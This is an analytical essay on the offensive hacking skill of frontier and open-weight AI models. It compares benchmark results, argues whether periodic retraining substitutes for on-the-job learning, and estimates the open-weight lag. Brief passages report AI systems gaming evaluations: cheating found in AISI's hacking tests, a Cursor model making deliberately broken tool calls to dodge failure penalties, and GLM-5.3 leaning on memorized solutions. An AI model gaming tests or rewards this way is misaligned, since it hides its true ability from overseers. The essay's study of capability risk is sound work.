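In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. So with the same number of runs, the newer model caused a little over twice as many of these crashes, far less than the tenfold increases that Glasswing's partners described. Crashes in one collection of programs aren't the same as confirmed flaws in Firefox, but the contrast supports Epoch AI's suspicion that heavier searching explains a good part of the Glasswing numbers. The difference was much larger for the most serious result, complete control of the program, which Mythos Preview achieved on ten targets and the older models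 on none.

### Old and new models with the same budget

The best way to isolate the effect of training is to give an old and a new model the same budget and scaffold. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 157 successes and Opus 4.6 had 15 when both used Claude Code and had two hours per task. On ExploitBench, where all models used the same scaffold and had a limit of 300 turns, only Mythos Preview achieved full code execution.

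Carlini and colleagues also gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181. At its success rate, Opus 4.6 would need about ninety times as many attempts to match that, and it might still never solve the harder cases.

Memory of published exploits could explain part of such a difference. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using 12 attacks on smart contracts that were all reported after the tested models' training data ended. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Each model had eight tries per contract in a simulation, and only Mythos Preview exploited all 12.

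However, two models with the same token budget may use very different amounts of computing, because a larger model does more computing for each token. Training can also teach a model to work for longer. On a general set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.44, even though the models are the same size. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the newer model writes more before it finishes.

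Z.ai's ExploitGym results allow a rough calculation of how much each cause contributes. GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks in two hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 130 in six, a gain of 101. There are two ways to divide it:

| Order of changes | From retraining | From extra time | Retraining's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain first, then add time | 76 tasks | 25 tasks | 75% |
| Add time first, then retrain | 91 tasks | 10 tasks | 90% |

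The share of the gain that comes from retraining depends on whether the new model or the extra time is counted first, because the newer model made better use of the extra four hours. In either order, retraining accounts for at least three quarters of the gain for this pair of models on this test, assuming Z.ai tested both the same way. Computing would probably account for a larger share if GLM-5.2 were given a hundred times as long instead of three times.

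Retraining also explains most of the longer trend in AISI's time horizons. AISI kept the token budget fixed, so the doubling every 4.7 months can't come from larger budgets. At that pace, a year of new releases makes the horizon nearly six times as long. Lyptus's fivefold increase in tokens made it at most 3.4 times as long. An attacker can combine the two by running each new model with a larger budget. But repeating the gain from tokens alone would mean multiplying spending each time, while a better model can do more with the same number of tokens.

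## Does periodic retraining do the work of learning on the job?

Sceptics argue that serious attacks need growing skill, that skill grows through practice, and that a released model doesn't learn from practice, so the danger it poses is limited by the skill it had at release. Commercial models don't learn from practice after release, if learning means changing the weights. It is also largely true that skill grows through practice, since developers improve models partly by having them practise on tasks that a computer can check. But that practice happens in the developer's training runs, and users get the benefit with the next release.

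The argument therefore depends on whether attackers need anything that training runs can't supply. They seem to need very little beyond training for general hacking ability. It is less clear whether training can supply knowledge of a specific target or the ability to adjust to defenders.

### General hacking ability

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the limit on a new model's skill rises nearly sixfold in a year. People improve more slowly. The best models took two years to go from solving beginners' puzzles to solving ones meant for people with more than ten years of security experience.

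Training gives models far more practice than anyone could get in a career, so this comparison doesn't show that they learn more than people from each attempt. But a victim's losses depend on the attacker's skill, regardless of how the attacker acquired it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which is a better reason for caution. Cheating may have inflated some scores, but it can't easily explain the new flaws that models have found in real software.

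The first premise is also doubtful here. Mythos Preview could finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company, without using anything from its earlier attempts. If a model can complete an attack in a single session, it doesn't have to improve from one attack to the next.

### The cost of waiting for the next release

A frozen model does fall behind while it waits for a replacement. Compare it with an imaginary model that its developer updates continuously, so that its horizon doubles every D months without a pause. If releases come T months apart, then just before replacement the frozen model's horizon is shorter by a factor of

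2^(T/D)

The table gives this factor for AISI's estimate of 4.7 months and for its earlier estimate of 8.

| Months between releases | Halfway to replacement, D = 4.7 | Just before replacement, D = 4.7 | Just before replacement, D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 ten weeks after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks after that. But GPT-5.6 had hardly improved on GPT-5.5, so people who used only OpenAI's models waited about four months for a real gain in hacking skill. Four months corresponds to a factor of 1.8.

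Such factors have a modest effect on an attack's chances. If the frozen model completes a task half the time, and β is 0.86, as estimated earlier from software tasks, the continuously updated model would complete it 59% of the time at the end of a three-month wait and 68% at the end of a six-month one. An attacker with the frozen model could do better than either by trying twice, which would give him a 75% chance if the tries were independent.

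The gap is larger if new lessons take time to get into a release. Suppose the developer stops adding training material two months before each release. On its first day, the new release is behind a model that absorbs every lesson immediately by a factor of 1.3. After three months, it is behind by a factor of 2.1.

These figures depend on the estimate of D. When AISI left out one model at a time, D ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which puts the six-month factor between 2.3 and 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. If they were the start of faster growth, waiting six months makes a bigger difference than the table shows.

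The calculation also assumes that learning on the job would add skill only as fast as retraining does, and a sceptic would reject this. She might think that a model able to learn from each intrusion would improve much faster. Suppose such a learner's horizon doubles every d months, it keeps everything it learns, and d is shorter than D. After n months, if a new release has just come out, the learner leads it by

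2^(n(1/d − 1/D))

If d is three months, the lead is 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two. Retraining would then never catch up, no matter how often developers released new models.

Nobody has measured d for hacking. The closest evidence comes from Cursor, which retrains its programming model on people's reactions to it as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that the retraining made the model's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied replies 3.1% less common. Those gains are small for so much experience, and the feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of it.

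The model also learned some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the rule. A gang that trained a model on its own intrusions would have far less data and probably fewer people to catch such mistakes.

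This suggests that simply feeding today's models their own experience wouldn't make d very short, although a better learning method could need only a few examples, as people often do.

### Can notes replace experience of one network?

Retraining won't teach a model about one company's network unless the developer has that company's data, so an attacker has to rely on the model's context and notes. Patel thought notes were a poor substitute for experience and compared using them to teaching someone the saxophone by letter.

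One answer to Patel is that he didn't push this approach nearly far enough. His imaginary pupil gets a page of instructions, but a model can get hundreds of thousands of words, including worked examples of what its user likes. It can also write programs to do the difficult parts. Its user can restart it from the same state as often as he wants, which a music teacher can't do with a child. A programmer could stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement, as it did to Patel, by putting the reason for the improvement in a comment beside the code, where the model would see it before making the change.

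Much of this applies to hacking. Once a model has written a script that logs into a company's database, a later copy can run it without working out how to get in. But the target doesn't reset when the model restarts, so the company still has its logs from the first attempt and may have changed the password.

On a related view, a model keeps notes about its particular workplace, while gains in general intelligence come with the next model, which receives those notes. The space for notes then has to last only until the next release. Suppose a model with a million-token context reserves 400,000 tokens for notes and adds 5,000 a day. It has room for 80 days, or most of a three-month release cycle, even if it never shortens the notes or moves details into separate files. The new model can then tidy up what the old one wrote.

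*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on AI memory, argues that a model reading its context probably recombines ideas it already has, while changes to its weights could give it new ones. Notes may therefore not be enough. No set of notes would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo an expert hacker, for example. But an attacker working on one network for a few months mostly needs facts, such as names, passwords and the connections between machines, and will seldom need an idea that is missing from a recent model's training.

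A model doesn't know about flaws published after its training data ends, but someone can give it the announcement to read. GPT-6 Astra exploited some browser flaws of this kind.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff had several released models attack a test copy of AISI's own research platform. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials. They found critical flaws that AISI hadn't known about. One attack combined five steps and let an ordinary user access other users' work. A model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

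Retraining had not taught the models about those flaws, since AISI itself didn't know of them. The models learned enough about an unfamiliar system during the exercise to find the flaws, while their weights stayed frozen. They started inside the system, and in one version a security researcher approved each action and pursued promising leads himself. But the models also found the main weakness when they worked on their own.

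The exercise also showed that the models lacked the kind of knowledge Patel says people build up at work. When they only read the source code, many of the problems they reported as serious turned out to be harmless. Some were deliberate compromises, and other parts of the system already prevented some of the rest. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort these out, because they knew the platform's history. An intruder needs this knowledge less, since he can try each weakness and see whether it works.

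### How much do models gain from experience?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve over a series of related jobs. In one of its six tests, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent formats, and it scores higher for using fewer queries. A model that remembers the layout should need fewer queries as the test goes on. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

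A strong model might score well without learning anything. To separate the two, the researchers run the same system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on each question. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 40% of the maximum without experience and 55% with it, it has closed 0.15/0.60, or 25%, of the gap to the maximum, and that is its gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context had the highest average gain over the six tests, 25.4%, beating systems built specially to manage memory. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and larger model, gained 19.5% with the same method, so a better model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience.

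These results support Patel more than his critics. The frozen models improved with experience but left about three quarters of the possible gain unused. Asawa and colleagues also found that models often held on to early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. An intruder who wrongly decides on the first day that a server is unimportant may never go back to it. However, Claude Code gained 43.6% on the database test, which is the test most like exploring a company's network. All the models date from before the summer of 2026, and the researchers didn't test any method that updates the weights.

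*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly, comparing a penetration-testing agent's results with and without notes on which parts of a target it had already examined. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the targets were three practice machines with known weaknesses. It broke into all three in every run. On one machine, Tr0ll, it averaged 6.3 planning decisions with notes and 9.0 without. But the notes were meant to stop the agent from repeating its own work, and it never repeated any in either condition. With three runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

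The test is weak evidence about whether notes help in long attacks, because the agent had no chance to forget anything important. The notes also started empty in every run, so the agent could not use what it had learned in earlier attacks on the same machine.

An older agent, running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, got stuck on two of the machines. On one of them, Tr0ll, it found a file whose name was the password, tried the file's contents instead, and then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. Claude Opus 5 never got into a harder machine, Enigma, in three runs. It spent nearly all of its 60 decisions exploring and testing. It remembered its findings but hardly ever tried to exploit them, and kept breaking its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions.

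Lovelace and colleagues suggest that planning limits these agents more than memory does. If so, hacking skill will grow as new models plan better, and better notes will add little. Opus 4.8 completed the two machines that the older agent had failed to complete, which fits this view, but the two agents differed in so many other ways that the improvement may not be due to the model. Solutions to the practice machines are also public and may have been in the training data.

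Developers may be able to fix the same failures before release by training models to judge better when to give up. A sceptic could instead see a failure to learn from practice, because someone who has guessed ten passwords without success usually tries something else, and a model that doesn't is ignoring evidence it already has. But learning on the job would have to work within a single attack to fix this.

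### Defenders who respond

The sceptic's case is strongest when the target organisation actively responds to the attack. The first premise is plausible in that situation, because an intruder whose first method stops working needs another. Retraining can teach general ways of dealing with defenders, but not how a particular security team is currently behaving.

The main tests don't include active defenders. AISI wrote in July 2026 that its ranges still had none, and by late October its blog had announced no results from the planned defended ranges. Zero Energy has no security team either.

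The evidence from elsewhere is indirect, and most of it favours the sceptic. For example, three OpenAI models in a row did about equally well on Irregular's evasion tasks. One of the six tests in Continual Learning Bench is poker, where a player can benefit from learning an opponent's habits, but the best system gained almost nothing from experience there.

AISI's exercise on its own platform included real detection software. A basic commercial alarm system raised no alerts, but a more advanced one flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take over credentials. A security team that acted on those warnings could have locked the model out, but the exercise didn't test what the model would have done next.

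A model with frozen weights could still look for another route when a password stops working, and the person running it could rewrite its instructions. The sceptic has to show that a model that updated its weights while working would respond much better, and there is no evidence on that either. For now, the lack of tests is a reason to be uncertain about attacks on well-defended networks, not to be confident that they will fail.

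### Is retraining just a slow way of learning on the job?

One could reply to the sceptic that retraining is a form of learning from experience. The developer notices where a model fails, builds practice tasks and trains a better model. If we treat the developer and its models as one system, that system keeps learning even though each model's weights are frozen.

The retraining argument concedes the sceptic's second premise, that models need practice and feedback to improve and somebody has to arrange it. Patel can still say that an employee who improves only when sent away for retraining isn't much of a learner. But the argument does answer the claim about danger as far as general ability is concerned. A hospital faces the same danger whether the model attacking it learned its methods in a data centre in spring or in another hospital's network last week.

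The interval between releases also has no natural lower limit. If Cursor's five-hour cycle raised hacking skill at AISI's rate, the model would trail a continuous learner by about 0.1% just before each update. Anyone who argues that only true continual learning is dangerous would therefore have to point to what the learner learns from, because its speed would be practically the same.

Developers choose the tasks they train on, so retraining won't usually teach a model what a criminal found out about a particular bank. The developer of a closed model may see some of the criminal's attempts in its logs, but it is more likely to close his account than to train on them. Cursor is exploring versions of its model for individual organisations, which would bring retraining closer to learning about one workplace. An attacker with an open-weight model could try retraining it on his own records, if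 he had enough of them.

Retraining also lets developers control when hacking skill rises, because they can test a new model before release, delay it or limit who gets it. If models improved during attacks, nobody could do this. The sceptic is right that frozen weights have this advantage, though it depends on what developers choose to release.

This reliance on retraining may not last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for storing experience in the weights may be closer to use than people assume. The essay calls this an overhang because models already have huge long-term and short-term memories and lack only a way to move information from one to the other. Its best example is Hope, a design from the researchers behind Google's Titans, in which some parts of the network change quickly during use and others slowly. In one experiment, models learned two little-known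 languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from its context largely forgot the first language, while an existing model with Hope's memory system added retained nearly all of it.

That is an impressive result, but it came from a small model, and the largest one built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion parameters. Running such a system for many customers is also expensive. A provider normally saves money by processing many customers' requests together with one set of weights, which it couldn't do if each customer had different weights. According to the essay, early uses are therefore likely to be ones in which the provider computes an update once and shares it. That would be another kind of batch retraining.

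Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Downes thinks people may one day cite the paper as a turning point. But repairing known damage is easier than learning from an unfamiliar computer network, where nobody can tell the model what the right answer was. If such methods do start to work well, the sceptic's argument implies that hacking will become more dangerous.

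### Which attacks need more than general skill?

No study has sorted attacks in this way, so the table is a judgment based on the evidence above.

| Operation | Is general skill enough? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public source code for flaws | Yes | Tokens, and a way to check the findings |
| Exploiting a newly published flaw on many unpatched machines | Yes, for a strong enough model | A description of the flaw |
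| Breaking into a small, weakly defended network within a day | Usually | Facts about the network, most of which fit in the context |
| Attacking an unusual industrial plant | Sometimes | Knowledge of equipment that few documents describe |
| Staying hidden in a monitored network for months | Probably not | Lasting notes, and new methods when defenders respond |

The sceptical argument is weakest for the first three, which include the attacks easiest to repeat on many victims. It is strongest for espionage against a careful organisation, where the intruder can't move on to an easier target. Even there, a human team could supply the memory and judgment and leave the technical work to a frozen model.

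### An experiment that could separate the two views

None of the continual-learning tests listed in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) covers hacking. They deal with subjects such as programming, databases, forecasting and games, but their method would carry over easily to hacking. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for instance, gives an agent 100 related tasks in a row, lets it save reusable skills after each one, and compares its results with those of an agent that does every task separately.

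For hacking, researchers could build a simulated company with no published solution and have a model attack it five times. They would run the series under five conditions:

- an older release with no memory of earlier attacks
- the same release with its own notes
- the same release with the full record of earlier attacks
- the same release with its weights updated after each attack
- a newer release with no memory

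Every condition would have the same tools and token budget. If retraining provides most of the benefit of learning on the job, the newer release should do at least as well on the fifth attack as the older one with updated weights. If the sceptic is right, the model with updated weights should outperform all the others, by a margin that grows with each attack. If notes are enough, the model with updated weights should do no better than the model with notes.

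The researchers could then move every model to a second company with a different network. Any improvement that disappeared would have been knowledge of the first company, and any that remained would be general skill. In another version, a defender would fix the weakness the model used last time and change the passwords it stole. The defender would have to follow the same rules in every condition.

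Ten attempts per condition, the number AISI has often used on its ranges, would be too few. Researchers would need about 42 series in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. That makes 1,050 attacks for the first company. If each cost $50, as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy did, the total would be about $52,500. Updating the weights would cost extra, and only a developer or someone with an open-weight model could do it.

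## How long before a new capability is in a model anyone can download?

Tests from 2026 suggest that open-weight models match the hacking skill of closed models after about four to seven months. This delay is called the open-weight lag. Once people can download a model with that skill, its developer can no longer monitor them, ban them or rely on the model's safeguards, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

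### Estimates of the lag

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. On its short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

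The open-weight models were further behind on long attacks. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so on this range it lagged by more than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

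The open-weight models also cost much less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at "The Last Ones" using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though the extra attempts won't help much if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

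Lyptus Research estimated that GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the best closed model, according to The Decoder. That matches Lyptus's recent doubling time, so by its figures GLM-5's horizon was about half as long as the best closed model's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but finds its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

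In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. This latest estimate of the lag is the longest of the year for a leading open-weight model on a broad set of hacking tests.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January–September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
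| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Time horizon | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

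Some researchers measure the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, and others measure it on the day they publish. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date r with a score of s, and F(s) is the date on which a closed model first reached that score. The lag at release is

r − F(s)

If no better open-weight model has appeared by a later date t, the lag has become

t − F(s)

and it grows by a day every day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example from tests of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. On December 3, it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag was 93 days.

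Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 also measures the lag as of the day it was published. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the index. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. If Mythos Preview was the first closed model to pass 160, the lag was a little over six months when Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16. But it was under five months when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. The October figure therefore doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since AISI's study.

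The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only those available to the public, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI counts Mythos Preview, even though only selected organisations could use it. Counting from a restricted release makes the lag longer, but is right for judging how much time defenders had.

The measured delay also depends on the test. Axios reports that in August, GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5, then two months old, on CyberGym. But on ExploitBench, it was still 24 percentage points behind Mythos 5, released at the same time as Fable 5. CyberGym scores were already close to the maximum, so newer closed models had little room to stay ahead.

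Many tests probably make the lag look too short. An open-weight model is almost always newer than the closed model it matches, so its training data may include flaws and solutions published in between. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs. Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorized during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and the memorized code only supported its conclusion. Closed models also use memorized code, but more recent training data gives a model more to draw on.

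*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests of general ability with private ones, whose answers are less likely to be in training data. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that companies hosting open-weight models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores and overstate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

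The lag in general ability has not steadily shortened. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo (December 1, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag in hacking may be narrowing, as AISI found, but AISI's two ranges overlap, and one or two good releases can change the result.

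### A joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American institutes tested it in between. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* give these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
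|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had finished it before, and the best of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten.

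K3's lag depends on which of these results we use. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 managed in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. The first closed model to finish the attack did so in April, three months before K3. But in April, Mythos Preview could also turn about half of the ExploitBench flaws into full code execution. K3 couldn't do this with any of them in July, so nobody could yet say how long the lag for that skill would be.

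Irregular got similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario on CyScenarioBench, but closed models had begun doing so early in 2026. K3 solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges, which use real products. Irregular thinks open-weight models mostly know enough about hacking but are less reliable over long attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because K3 also did badly on ExploitBench, which doesn't require a model to move through a network.

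K3 is hard to run, even if its weights are free. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A criminal group could rent suitable machines, but someone who wants to run a model at home may have to wait longer for a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models' general performance within a year.

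### GLM-5.3 and the five-month claim

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about a month after K3 came out. On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers published their own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They recall that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview "five months ago" as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. They had expected other models with this ability to follow, and write that these "have now arrived".

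Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper one, and warnings about open-weight models help justify its decision to restrict its own. But other testers found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building exploits, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's article on GLM-5.3 (2026). Z.ai itself delayed releasing the weights because it thought the model was so capable.

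Anthropic's figure of five months is consistent with Epoch AI's six to seven because they measure different things. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 7. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a little under five months later. Nearly six months had passed since the announcement when Anthropic's post appeared, and more than six when Epoch AI made its estimate.

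Anthropic was also asking a different question, which was when an open-weight model could first build the kind of exploits Mythos Preview could. Building them as well as Mythos Preview is a higher standard, and GLM-5.3 hadn't met it. In October, it was still five points behind on Epoch AI's index. On ExploitGym, with two hours per task, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits and Mythos Preview built 157. The gap looks smaller on ExploitBench, where Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. But CAISI used its own version of the test, on which GLM-5.2 scored three points lower than Z.ai had reported. So an open-weight model could build such exploits within five months, but after six months none on Epoch AI's index had matched Mythos Preview.

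### From months to skill

Six months matters more if skill is growing quickly. The earlier formula for a frozen model waiting for its replacement applies here too. With a doubling time of D, a lag of L months makes the horizon shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

AISI estimates that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that lags by four months has a horizon 1.8 times shorter, and one that lags by seven months has a horizon 2.8 times shorter. The lags of 6 to 10 months that AISI found in 2025 would make the horizon 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter.

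These gaps have a moderate effect on a single attack. If the best closed model completes a task half the time and β (which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer) is again 0.86, an open-weight model with a horizon 1.8 times shorter would complete the task 38% of the time. One with a horizon 2.8 times shorter would complete it 29% of the time. Two independent tries would raise the chances to 61% and 50%. At AISI's prices, two attempts at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 cost $92, only slightly more than one with Opus 4.6. In practice the second try would help less than this, but an attacker can make up for part of the lag by spending more.

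A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in skill. If the doubling time fell to three months, a lag of four to seven months would mean a gap of 2.5 to 5.0 times, slightly larger than the gap from the longer lags of 2025.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the closed models' progress jumped in April 2026. Suppose an open-weight model had the same score as GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5. On April 6, it would have been about a month behind the closed models, with almost no gap in score. A day later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its lag would have grown by only one day, but it would have been eight points behind on Epoch AI's index.

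After such a jump, the lag can also hide an open-weight model's progress. Closed models passed every score between GPT-5.4's and Mythos Preview's in April, so the lag for any score in that range is measured from about the same date. Open-weight developers could therefore close most of the eight-point gap without shortening the lag.

The conversion failed badly for Kimi K3. The leading US models achieved code execution on 20 of 41 ExploitBench flaws. If K3's horizon had been 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter than theirs, we would expect it to succeed on 12 to 15, but it succeeded on none. Using a value of β measured on software tasks may explain part of the error, but the main problem is probably that the closed models had just made an unusually large advance in this skill. AISI had warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview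 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models can also improve suddenly. A month after K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A defender relying on K3's score would have greatly overestimated how much time was left.

### Are the followers copying?

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many requests, x₁, x₂ and so on, and saves its answers, y₁, y₂ and so on. It then adjusts the weights θ of its own model to make those answers more likely, which means making this sum as small as possible:

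−Σ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Distillation can help when reinforcement learning stalls because the model never succeeds at a task. The model can imitate a record of a stronger model solving the task, and once it succeeds occasionally, it can improve through its own practice. But the developer first needs access to a stronger model, so distillation works better for catching up with that model than for surpassing it.

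The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and it thinks K3's results fit the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacks, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might do well on ordinary tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

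The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had trained K3 mostly on its own and done little work on hacking. If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, as Anthropic's researchers say, distilling those general abilities should also pass on some of the hacking skill. That casts doubt on the idea that K3 could have learned programming from Fable without learning much about exploits.

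The timing limits how much K3 could have learned from Fable. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and K3 on July 16, which left Moonshot about five weeks to collect answers, train on them and prepare the release. That may be long enough for a late round of post-training, but not for most of the work on a model of K3's size. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that are subject to US export controls. The extra computing power could explain K3's progress instead of, or along with, training on Fable's answers.

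GLM-5.3 is better evidence that a developer can make large gains in hacking without copying exploits from a closed model. Z.ai credits all the gains over GLM-5.2 to its own post-training, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports. But this doesn't rule out that earlier GLM models learned from other companies' outputs.

One case, though only one, suggests that keeping the strongest closed model private doesn't much lengthen the usual lag before open-weight models catch up in hacking. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, yet an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared within five months, no later than AISI's earlier results would suggest. If distillation were the main reason that open-weight models catch up, the lag should have been longer, because rivals couldn't collect Mythos Preview's answers. However, they could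 still use GPT-5.5 and other public models.

### What did defenders gain from the delay?

Anthropic used the delay to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, whose partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in just over six weeks. OpenAI also limits its most capable hacking models to vetted users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting registration requirement with Z.ai's temporary restrictions on GLM-5.3.

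Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install a fix. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of H months, and each flaw takes d months to fix. The share they have fixed when the head start ends is

(H − d)/H

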